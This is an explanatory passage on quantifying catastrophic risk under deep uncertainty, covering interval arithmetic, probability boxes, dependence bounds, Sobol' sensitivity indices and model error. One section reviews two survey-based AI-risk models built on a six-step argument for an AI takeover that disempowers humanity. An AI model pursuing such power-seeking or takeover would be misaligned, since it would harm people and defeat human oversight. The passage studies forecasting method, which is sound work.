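Many analysts would use Monte Carlo sampling instead. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution with an average and percentiles. But this requires a distribution for each input and an assumption about whether and how the inputs are related, and the ranges alone provide neither.

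For small probabilities, analysts often choose a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling the same weight. A hazard probability between 0.05 and 0.10 is then as likely as one between 0.10 and 0.20. Under a uniform distribution, the second interval would be twice as likely as the first because it is twice as wide. Analysts may draw the inputs independently or make them move together perfectly, so that a high draw for one input always comes with equally high draws for the others.

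| Distribution of each input | How the inputs go together | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | Independently | 0.0021 |
| Log-uniform | Perfectly together | 0.0047 |
| Uniform | Independently | 0.0053 |
| Uniform | Perfectly together | 0.0086 |

All four rows fit the stated ranges equally well, and the highest mean is four times the lowest. (These are arithmetic means. The geometric mean is about 0.0012 in both log-uniform rows, and forecasters disagree about which average to report.)

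The choice matters even more for the worst cases. With independent log-uniform inputs, there is a 2% chance that the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 100, compared with 17% if the inputs move together. The middle 90% of the independent results runs from 0.0002 to 0.0073, a factor of about 36 instead of 600, because a high draw for one input is usually combined with moderate draws for the others. Running the simulation for longer would calculate the consequences of assuming independence more exactly, but it would not test that assumption.

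Independence is hard to defend here. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the events, but the analysts' errors about the three probabilities may still be related. If the technology is more powerful than they think, or the agency is worse run, all three probabilities are likely to be nearer the top of their ranges. Perfect agreement among the inputs is an extreme assumption too, but independence requires that the analysts would learn nothing about containment from the true hazard rate.

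Ferson asked subscribers to a risk analysis mailing list to multiply two inputs, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known about either. About two-thirds of the 55 respondents used interval arithmetic and got a range of 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, usually Monte Carlo sampling from uniform distributions. That method makes values near the middle much more likely than values near the ends, and Ferson objects that nothing in the question supports this.

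He allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, as opposed to a quantity that varies from case to case. The three probabilities in the invented example are single unknown numbers, so someone who prefers exact distributions can fairly claim this exception. But the exception doesn't settle much, because the uniform and log-uniform distributions both spread weight evenly over a range, and the uniform gives a mean two and a half times as high.

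### Building a probability box

Analysts often know more than a range but less than a full distribution. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya list the lack of input distributions as one of the major criticisms of probabilistic risk assessment. A probability box (p-box) lets analysts use the facts they have without inventing the rest of the distribution.

Suppose strains of a disease kill between 0% and 30% of the people they infect, the average across strains is 10%, and nobody has published anything more. How likely is the next strain to kill at least 20%?

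The known facts allow any chance from 0 to 0.5. The chance is 0 if every strain kills exactly 10%, and 0.5 if half the strains kill nobody and the other half kill 20%. It can't be higher, because if more than half the strains killed at least 20%, the average would exceed 10% even if the rest killed nobody.

Repeating this reasoning for every fatality rate produces the two curves of the p-box. Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, gives the formulas. If the quantity has a minimum a, a maximum b and a mean m, the chance that it is x or less is:

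- between 0 and (b − m) / (b − x), when x is below the mean
- between (x − m) / (x − a) and 1, when x is between the mean and the maximum

For the disease, a is 0, b is 0.3 and m is 0.1.

| Fatality rate | Lowest chance of this rate or less | Highest chance of this rate or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 1 |
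| 30% | 1 | 1 |

More facts bring the curves closer together. If the analysts also knew that the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, the highest possible chance of a strain that kills at least 20% would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If they knew only the minimum and maximum, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

Iskandar developed these formulas for health economics, where the official guidance is to choose a standard distribution whose range matches the parameter's possible values, such as a beta distribution for a parameter between 0 and 1. This is convenient, but it imposes an exact shape that nobody has checked.

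Analysts can also build a p-box from a small sample. Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, do this for electricity blackouts, where data are scarce and mistakes are expensive. Their method leaves some of the probability free to lie anywhere between the smallest and largest possible values, so it allows for blackouts worse than any in the sample. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws repeatedly from the observed values and so can't produce such blackouts. If the free probability starts with the weight of one observation, it makes up 5% of the total after 19 observations. The upper estimate of the average damage then includes 5% of the worst possible damage, even before any allowance for sampling error.

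A p-box loses some information because it keeps only the two curves. The disease's p-box, for example, includes distributions with an average below 10%, even though the facts rule them out. Tindemans and Strbac add that a p-box can't express that a quantity never falls within some gap in the middle of its range. A credal set can keep both kinds of fact. The p-box is easier to calculate with, and the lost information can make the answer too wide but never too narrow.

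### Running a model on a probability box

Most forecasts combine several inputs, so the analyst has to pass a p-box through a model, usually by cutting it into slices. Suppose the next strain will infect between 1 million and 10 million people, with a median of 2 million, and the model multiplies the number infected by the fatality rate to get the number of deaths.

The analyst first cuts the probability scale for each input into equal slices and finds the widest interval of values that each slice could contain. The upper curve gives the lower end of the interval, and the lower curve gives the higher end. For the fatality rate, four slices give the intervals 0–13.3%, 0–20%, 0–30% and 3.3–30%, each with a probability of 0.25. For the number infected, two slices give 1–2 million and 2–10 million, each with a probability of 0.5.

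The analyst pairs every slice of one input with every slice of the other, which gives eight cells, and runs the model over each cell to find the fewest and most deaths possible in that cell.

| Fatality rate | Deaths if 1–2 million are infected | Deaths if 2–10 million are infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13.3% | 0–0.27 million | 0–1.33 million |
| 0–20% | 0–0.40 million | 0–2 million |
| 0–30% | 0–0.60 million | 0–3 million |
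| 3.3–30% | 0.03–0.60 million | 0.07–3 million |

The last step is to combine the cells. The lower probability of more than 2.5 million deaths is the total probability of the cells that lie entirely above 2.5 million. There are none, so it is 0. The upper probability is the total probability of the cells that lie at least partly above 2.5 million, which are the two at the bottom right. If the two inputs are independent, each cell has a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the upper probability is 0.25. Repeating this for every number of deaths gives a p-box for the result.

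Thinner slices make the answer more accurate. With very thin ones, the upper probability here falls to 0.2. The error from thick slices only widens the range, so the range still includes every value consistent with the evidence.

The method works even if the analyst can only feed inputs to the model and read its output, but it can take a lot of computing. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, calculates that 20 inputs with five slices each would produce about 95 trillion cells, and suggests running only a representative selection. Each cell may also take many runs, because although a simple multiplication has its lowest and highest outputs at the corners of the cell, a more complicated model may peak somewhere in the middle.

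If the analysts use only their ranges, this method gives the same result for the agency's forecast as before, 0.00005 to 0.03. Each input then has a single slice, so the whole forecast is a single cell.

### When nobody knows how the events go together

The agency's range also depends on each probability being the chance of a step given the steps before it. In practice the numbers may come from separate records, with one office counting hazards, another logging containment failures and a third studying how emergencies spread. If 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 were overall probabilities from such records, multiplying them would still give 0.00225, but this would be correct only if the three events were independent.

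If nobody knows how two events E and F are related, the probability that both happen must still lie within limits that the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935:

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which forces the events to overlap. For three events, the limits become max(0, P(E) + P(F) + P(G) − 2) and min(P(E), P(F), P(G)).

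With 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, the probability of all three can be anything from 0 to 0.10. The upper limit is 44 times the figure for independent events, and it applies if the conditions for escalation arise only when the hazard and the containment failure have both happened. If the analysts also used the full ranges for the three numbers, the limits would be 0 and 0.25. They can avoid nearly all of this extra uncertainty by asking for conditional probabilities from the start, if somebody knows enough to answer.

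When events are rare, independence is close to the most optimistic assumption. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a thousand will fail together one time in a million if they are independent, but one time in a thousand if the same cause defeats both. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, list many such causes, including fire, flooding, vibration, contamination and a shared history of manufacture. They report that in engineering these common causes often contribute more to the risk than random hardware failures. They also warn that parts designed to work independently may stop doing so in abnormal conditions such as a fire. Such conditions matter most in a forecast of catastrophe.

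The probability that at least one of several events happens has similar limits. It can't be lower than the largest individual probability or higher than the sum of them all. For example, if the averages in the Delphi study of AI risks are right, the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the highest single risk. The upper limit is 100%, because 18 risks of at least 10% each add up to more than 100%.

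### Unknown dependence between quantities

The same problem arises with quantities such as infections and fatality rates. Ferson gives an example in which the distribution of each input is known exactly. One input has a median of 2 and varies by about 10%, and the other has a median of 5 and varies by about 20%. If they are independent, their product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases. If the dependence between them is unknown, the percentage could be anything from 0 to 25%.

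Repeating the simulation with every correlation from −1 to 1, as analysts sometimes do, doesn't in general cover this uncertainty. If the two inputs in Ferson's example rise and fall together perfectly, the product exceeds 14 only about 13% of the time, roughly half the true maximum probability. The highest values of one input are then matched with the highest values of the other, so those products go far above 14. More products would exceed 14 if the very high values of each input occurred with moderately high values of the other. A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee independence either, because many different relationships have zero correlation.

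Iskandar's June 2026 method deals with this by letting the probabilities of the cells vary. The slices, their total probabilities and the model's results for each cell stay fixed. Within those limits, a computer searches for the distributions of probability among the cells that make the outcome most likely and least likely. This search is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers can solve exactly.

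The disease example has only eight cells, so we can do this by hand. The two bottom rows have a total probability of 0.5, and so does the column for 2–10 million infections. If the strains in those rows are always the ones that spread widely, all of the 0.5 falls in the two cells at the bottom right. The upper probability of more than 2.5 million deaths is then 0.5, twice the figure for independent inputs.

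Iskandar tests the method on a model of imported livestock, adapted from earlier research. An inspector tests ten animals before letting a herd into the country. If the tests miss an infection, an outbreak may follow, and if they detect one, the whole herd is destroyed. Iskandar uses p-boxes for the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, and exact distributions for the test's two error rates. The infection rate is between 0.02% and 0.32%, with a median of 0.16%, and an outbreak costs between 5 and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. Dividing each of the four inputs into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells.

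The paper compares eleven sets of assumptions about dependence. Some specify the dependence fully with a copula, a formula for how quantities vary together that leaves each quantity's own distribution unchanged.

| Assumption about dependence | Probability that the loss exceeds 3 million | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 0–0.477 | 0.308–2.912 million |
| Specified pattern within each pair of inputs | 0–0.463 | 0.308–2.884 million |
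| Unknown between infection rate and outbreak cost, specified between the test's error rates | 0–0.500 | 0.308–3.024 million |
| Unknown between the disease inputs and the test inputs | 0–0.525 | 0.308–3.080 million |

For comparison, Iskandar also ran an ordinary Monte Carlo analysis, with an exact distribution for every input. The median loss was about 1.4 million under all eleven sets of assumptions, because the eleven runs had distributions in common. The p-boxes allow a median anywhere from about 0.3 to 3 million, so someone who saw only the Monte Carlo results could easily mistake their agreement for robustness.

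Dependence changes the results, as the paper emphasises, but in this model it matters much less than the vagueness of the inputs. The upper probability is 0.477 when everything is independent, and the most cautious assumption about dependence raises it only to 0.525. This fits a more general finding by Ferson and colleagues that when two inputs are combined and one is known only as a range, their dependence usually does not affect the bounds. Dependence matters most in cases like Ferson's product, where the analyst knows each input well.

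Small differences between the bounds under different assumptions are not reliable. An unknown pattern allows for every specified pattern, so it should never give narrower bounds than a specified one. In a few of Iskandar's comparisons its bounds are narrower, by 0.001 or 0.002 for the probability and by up to 0.056 million for the median. Iskandar does not explain this, but approximations in the calculation presumably cause it.

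### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The obvious objection is that a range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 33 doesn't help decision-makers. The range also reaches its top only if all three inputs take their worst values at once. Analysts who think this combination very unlikely have knowledge that interval arithmetic wrongly ignores.

The usual defence of wide bounds is that a narrower answer is only as good as the assumptions behind it. When the agency's three numbers are overall probabilities, the difference between "0 to 0.10" and "0.00225" comes entirely from assuming independence. Analysts who can defend that assumption should make it and report the single figure. Otherwise, they have no basis for treating 0.00225 as a finding about the technology, and calculating the wide bounds at least makes this clear.

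Analysts also usually know something about dependence, and partial knowledge can narrow the bounds a great deal. Suppose engineers are confident that each of the three failures makes the next one more likely and at most doubles its chance. The probability of catastrophe is then at least 0.00225 and at most 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.009. Without this knowledge, the upper bound is 0.10.

The same applies to the original ranges. Suppose the analysts treat each best guess as the mean of their beliefs about that input. If their uncertainties are independent, the mean probability of catastrophe is 0.00225, whatever the shapes of the distributions. If they assume nothing about how the uncertainties are related, the mean could be as high as 0.0089, about four times as much but less than a third of 0.03. The probability itself could still be 0.03, but for a choice that depends only on the mean, the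 analysts have ruled out most of the range without assuming anything about dependence.

Analysts can also rule out particular combinations of inputs. If they assumed that at most one of the three inputs was above its best guess, the highest possible result would fall from 0.03 to 0.006. They would need a strong reason to assume this, since a badly run agency would probably do worse than expected at several things at once.

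Getting this kind of knowledge from experts is difficult. Iskandar notes that most methods for questioning experts focus on one input at a time, and that there is little guidance on choosing a pattern of dependence. But the scientists in the tipping-point study by Kriegler and colleagues did estimate how the systems would affect each other.

Wide bounds can still be wrong. Iskandar warns that biased evidence may make the result misleading, however cautious the calculation was. For example, if the agency's drills were easier than a real emergency, containment might fail more than 40% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe could exceed 0.03 even though the arithmetic was correct.

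## Finding the inputs that drive the answer

The agency in the invented example has a range for the probability of catastrophe, 0.00005 to 0.03, but it probably doesn't have the resources to study all three steps in depth. Sensitivity analysis can show which inputs make the range so wide and which could change the decision.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest check is to move one input from the bottom of its range to the top while holding every other input at its best guess.

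| Input that moves | Result at the bottom | Result at the top | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard arises | 0.00075 | 0.0045 | 6 |
| Containment fails | 0.00075 | 0.0060 | 8 |
| Escalation | 0.00045 | 0.0056 | 12.5 |

Even in this small table, which input matters most depends on the measure. Varying escalation changes the result by the largest factor, but varying containment failure takes it to the highest value.

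The check also misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Raising the chance of containment failure from 0.15 to 0.40 adds 0.00375 to the result if the other two inputs are at their best guesses. If both are at the top of their ranges, it adds 0.01875, five times as much. Every result in the table is below 1%, so an agency that ran only this check might conclude that the probability couldn't reach 1%, when it could be as high as 3%.

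The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If three inputs each have a low, middle and high value, there are 27 combinations, and the check covers seven of them. With ten inputs, it covers 21 out of 59,049.

Some analysts change each input only slightly. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)*, call this local sensitivity analysis, as opposed to global methods, which cover the whole variation in the inputs. In the agency's formula, a 1% rise in any input raises the result by 1%, so a local test ranks all three inputs equally. It doesn't account for how much less the analysts know about escalation than about the hazard.

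Local tests are more useful when a simulation estimates the probability of a rare event and small changes to its settings change that probability a lot. Suppose water overtops a flood wall when the yearly peak is at least 4.75 standard deviations above average. If yearly peaks follow a normal distribution, the chance of this is about one in a million each year. If the average peak rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the probability rises by about 63%. Measuring that increase by simulating years at random would take many millions of simulated years, because the flood almost never happens.

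*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives limits on the sensitivity that don't require simulating each event. Sensitivity here means the relative change in the probability per unit change in a setting, which is about 5 for the flood wall. The standard limit, the Cramér–Rao bound, is about 1,000 in this case because it grows as the event becomes rarer. Applied to the flood wall, the paper's formula gives a limit of √(2 ln 1,000,000), or about 5.3. The same limit covers every event in the model that is at least as probable, so analysts can calculate it once and set aside the settings that can't matter much.

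### Dividing up the variance

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', measure how much of the variance in a result comes from each input when all of them vary at once. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one of the inputs, the first-order index is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Averaging Y over all the other inputs while Xᵢ is fixed gives one average for each value of Xᵢ. The numerator is the variance of these averages. The index is the share of Y's variance that Xᵢ accounts for by itself.

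The total index also includes the interactions:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody learned the values of all the other inputs.

Schöbi and Sudret explain how the two indices are related by splitting the model into a constant, a separate function for each input, a function for each pair of inputs, and so on. If the inputs are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the variance of the result. For three inputs, this gives:

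Var(Y) = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₁₂ + D₁₃ + D₂₃ + D₁₂₃

The first-order index for the hazard is D₁ divided by the total. Its total index adds D₁₂, D₁₃ and D₁₂₃ to the numerator, because each of them involves the hazard.

The calculation is easiest for the logarithm of the agency's result, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each input has a log-uniform distribution, the variance of its logarithm is (ln(top / bottom))² / 12. The squared logarithms are 3.21 for the hazard, 4.32 for containment and 6.38 for escalation, so their shares of the variance are about 23%, 31% and 46%. The first-order and total indices are the same because the inputs don't interact in a sum.

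For the probability itself, they differ:

| Input | Share of variance in the logarithm | First-order index for the probability | Total index for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard arises | 23% | 17% | 34% |
| Containment fails | 31% | 23% | 42% |
| Escalation | 46% | 32% | 54% |

The first-order indices for the probability add up to 72%, and interactions account for the other 28%. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction contributes to the total index of every input involved.

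An analyst can simplify a model by fixing any input whose total index is close to zero, because this will barely change the spread of the results. None of the agency's inputs has a total index that low. If the analyst can study only one input, it should be the one with the highest first-order index, which here is escalation.

The logarithm is better for explaining why experts differ by factors of ten or a hundred. But expected losses depend on the probability itself, so an agency deciding how much to spend should give more weight to the last two columns. All these figures assume that the inputs are independent, which is hard to defend here.

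### When the indices become ranges

Sobol' indices require a distribution for each input. Analysts who cannot justify one may be able to justify a probability box (p-box) instead. Schöbi and Sudret use p-boxes in which the type of distribution is known but its parameters are known only to lie within ranges. They calculate the Sobol' index for every allowed set of parameters and report the lowest and highest values.

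Suppose the agency's analysts accept log-uniform distributions but disagree about where two of them should end. The top of the range for containment failure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, and the bottom of the range for escalation anywhere from 0.02 to 0.05. The shares of the variance in the logarithm are then ranges too:

| Input | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard arises | 20% | 42% |
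| Containment fails | 17% | 52% |
| Escalation | 22% | 55% |

Any of the three inputs could now be the most influential. The hazard comes first if the other two ranges are as narrow as the analysts allow, even though its own range hasn't changed. The earlier ranking, with escalation well ahead at 46%, was therefore not robust. (The three highest shares can't all occur together, because the shares add up to 100% for any one set of parameters.)

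This can take a lot of computing, since each set of parameters needs its own analysis. Schöbi and Sudret reduce the work by fitting a polynomial to the model and using each run of the model many times. They can reuse runs because the model's output depends only on the value of the input, not on the distribution it came from. For example, zero is at the 69th percentile of a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and at the 16th percentile if the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A single run at zero supplies a data point for both distributions.

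A method called pinching takes less work. It fixes one input and measures how much the range of the result shrinks. The top of the agency's full range is 600 times the bottom. Fixing the hazard reduces this ratio to 100, fixing containment reduces it to 75, and fixing escalation reduces it to 48. Pinching works with plain ranges, so the analysts don't have to choose a distribution. But they should try several fixed values, because the range may move as well as shrink. If escalation is fixed at 0.02, the result can't exceed 0.0024, whereas at 0.25 it can still reach 0.03.

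### Working backwards from a threshold

Often the agency only needs to know what would have to be true for the probability to cross some threshold, such as 1%, and doesn't need to explain all of the variation.

Robust decision making, an approach to planning when nobody can agree on the probabilities, handles this with a technique called scenario discovery. Analysts run a plan through thousands of possible futures and mark the ones where it fails. They then look for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes, usually a "box" that gives a range for each of a few inputs. When there are many inputs, a computer can find a box by starting with all the futures and repeatedly trimming off thin slices that contain few failures.

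A box should have high coverage, which is the proportion of all failures that fall inside it. It should also have high density, which is the proportion of the futures inside it that are failures. Improving one usually worsens the other. If the agency drew 10,000 sets of inputs from independent log-uniform distributions, about 235 of them would put the probability of catastrophe above 1%. Three boxes show the trade-off:

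| Hazard above | Containment failure above | Escalation above | Sets in the box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.083 | 1,409 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 176 | 83% | 63% |
| 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 52 | 100% | 22% |

The box in the top row doesn't depend on the distributions. If any input is below its limit, the probability can't exceed 1% anywhere in the agency's ranges. So the agency could rule out a probability above 1% by showing that containment fails less than 13% of the time, without learning anything more about the hazard or escalation.

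The middle row is more useful as a warning because it shows that the risk can exceed 1% without any extreme inputs. All three are above their best guesses but well below the tops of their ranges. Testing one input at a time would miss this combination.

### Two models of AI risk

Researchers applied some of these ideas to AI in two models, from 2022 and 2023. Both build on Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which splits the route to an AI takeover into six steps. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the steps to get about a 5% chance of takeover by 2070, and later raised that estimate to about 10%. The models rely on opinions from several years ago, so they are more useful now as examples of method than as forecasts.

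A health economist using the pseudonym Froolow built the earlier model for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow (2022) surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, including 14 who called themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow asked them about a catastrophe from an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming somebody invents one.

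| Step, given the earlier ones | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI receives inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
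| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

A one-at-a-time test suggests that the takeover step explains a little over half of the gap between the two groups, whereas Froolow attributes almost all of the gap to that step. Replacing the other group's average for the step (57.0%) with the experts' (75.9%) raises that group's product from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with 29.6% for the experts. Much of the remaining gap comes from the third step.

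To study the spread of opinion, Froolow created 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was about 9.7%. The headline figure was a geometric mean of 1.6%. Froolow calculated it by converting the probabilities to odds, taking their geometric mean, and converting the result back to a probability.

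The geometric mean is so low because a single low answer pulls down the whole product, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. In Froolow's illustration, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%. Removing outlying answers, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean to about 7%, so the headline estimate depended heavily on a few people.

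To find the most informative steps, Froolow compared the artificial forecasts below 3% with those above 35%, a simple method related to scenario discovery. The takeover step seemed the most informative, especially whether its probability was below about 50%. In the essay's summary, Froolow instead calls the difficulty of alignment the best early sign, because an answer of 20% or less almost always meant a low-risk forecast. But a product of probabilities can exceed 35% only if every one of them does, so such an answer at any step would rule out a high-risk forecast. The comparison therefore partly reflects how many low answers each step received. Sobol' indices would have given a clearer ranking.

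The later model came from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in which people can enter their own estimates and compare them with his reviewers' estimates. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%. The modellers then fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each of the six steps and combined the distributions as if they were independent. The combined distribution had half of its probability below 1% and a tenth above 15%.

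The modellers didn't formally rank the inputs, but they showed how far the reviewers disagreed about each. The reviewers' answers were spread almost evenly on whether sufficiently advanced AI would be feasible in the period. Nearly all of them put the probability that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe close to 100%. The timing of advanced AI therefore probably accounted for much of the spread in this model. Timing could not have contributed to the spread in Froolow's model, which assumed that AGI had been invented.

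### Which average to act on

Readers of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* soon objected that no one should act on 1.6% as the probability. The essay treats each artificial forecast as a world we might be living in. About 5% of those worlds have a risk of 50% or more, and they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

Using the wrong average can lead someone to reject a profitable bet. Suppose a bet wins $80 if an event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The event's probability is either 1% or 49%, with an even chance of each. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which wrongly implies an expected loss of $11. Someone who accepted many such bets would gain about $5 per bet on average.

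*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the general reason. For any two uncertain quantities:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

If the quantities are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is the product of the means. Being less sure about each step then leaves the mean risk unchanged, provided that the mean for each step stays the same. The modellers tested this by adding more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's original estimates. The median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. (It fell slightly because they had held the median of each step constant instead of its mean.)

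They call the apparent fall in risk an illusion and point out that the argument can be reversed. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves six separate problems. Greater uncertainty about the six solutions then lowers the median chance of survival, so the risk appears to rise.

Froolow took the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we have seen no alien civilisations. The effect is real there, because the paper estimated the probability that our galaxy contains no other civilisation we could detect. If the number of civilisations is either zero or ten billion, with an even chance of each, we can't tell from the average of five billion whether we are alone. For the risk of catastrophe, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, and its mean is the overall probability.

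Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts, though not one worth arguing over. Froolow added that any single average hides the more important finding. Suppose a buyer hears that houses in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then explains that the houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance, while the rest have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house before deciding whether to replace the wiring. Froolow argued that funders should likewise try to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

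Both halves of this reply have some merit. Combining several people's forecasts of the same event is a different task from averaging over worlds with different risks, and the geometric mean of odds has a good record at combining forecasts. But the artificial forecasts mix answers from different people, so most of them are not any real person's opinion. The advice to find out which world we live in is sound if the worlds differ in some fact that we could discover, as the houses do. We can't tell from the survey whether the worlds differ in this way. One respondent may answer 50% because they think everything depends on a future coin toss, while another may give the same answer because they think the risk is already settled at either 1% or 99%. Research could help only the second respondent.

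For independent log-uniform inputs, the agency's probability has an arithmetic mean of 0.0021 and a geometric mean of 0.0012. If a safeguard were worth buying whenever the probability was above 0.0015, the agency would buy it using the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean. It should use the arithmetic mean, because that gives the expected loss.

### How sensitivity analysis can mislead

An analyst can make almost any forecast look stable by choosing narrow ranges. If the agency varied each input by only 10% either way, the result would stay between 0.0016 and 0.0030. Froolow did something similar as a check, changing Carlsmith's inputs by at most 1%, and the result hardly differed from the original estimate. This was a fair test of the sampling method, but it would be worthless as a test of the forecast. A narrow range can also hide the influence of a single input. Shrinking the range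 for escalation to 0.08–0.12 cuts its share of the variance in the logarithm from 46% to 2%, without any new evidence about escalation. Analysts should therefore set and explain their ranges before they see how the result responds.

An input held fixed has a Sobol' index of zero, however uncertain it really is. It also doesn't appear in the ranking, so readers may not notice that it was fixed. Fixing an input may be a deliberate part of the question, as when a survey asks people to assume that AGI exists. But it is a mistake to fix an input because nobody knew what range to give it, since such inputs are often the most uncertain. Listing every fixed input, with the reason for fixing it, would let readers judge these choices.

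Even a correct ranking of the inputs can lead the agency to study the wrong thing, because an input that explains most of the variance may have no effect on the decision. Suppose the agency would act only if the probability were above 4%. No combination of its inputs gives a probability that high, so learning more about escalation wouldn't change the decision, despite escalation's 46% share of the variance. Or suppose the agency has to choose between two containment upgrades that cost the same and affect only how often containment fails. The chance of escalation multiplies the risk equally under both, so even perfect knowledge of it wouldn't show which upgrade to buy. The agency would learn more from testing the two upgrades against each other.

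## Testing the model itself

The agency's range of 0.00005 to 0.03 allows for wrong inputs but not for a wrong formula. The formula is correct only if every catastrophe requires a hazard, a containment failure and escalation. If a saboteur could release the technology without any hazard arising first, the true probability could be above 3% even if all three input ranges were accurate. Widening the ranges wouldn't help, because none of the inputs represents sabotage. Sensitivity analysis wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it ranks only the inputs in the formula.

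This is an example of model error, the possibility that the structure, theory or arithmetic behind a forecast is wrong, whatever its inputs.

### A correction for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include model error in a forecast. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the forecast is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

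P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Writing each part as a conditional probability gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even a report that calls a catastrophe impossible needs this correction, because setting P(X | A) to zero doesn't change the risk from a flawed argument.

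The correction matters only when the reported probability is very small and the harm is very large. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, whereas the same extra chance of a house fire isn't worth studying.

To judge how often careful work is wrong, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields.

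| Kind of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retracted papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Estimated retractions if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Wrong doses when hospitals give drugs | 1–2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Errors found in audits of working spreadsheets | About 88% |

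These rates measure different things. The flawed statistical results came largely from rounding and copying, and such slips would rarely make a dangerous experiment look safe. Retractions are more relevant, but they miss serious flaws that nobody noticed, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound. They found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments. The evidence suggests that an error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic for a long argument, but it does not establish a particular rate.

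### Theory, model and calculation

Analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its parameters. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the background theory. They separate three ways for an argument to fail, with a historical example of each:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.
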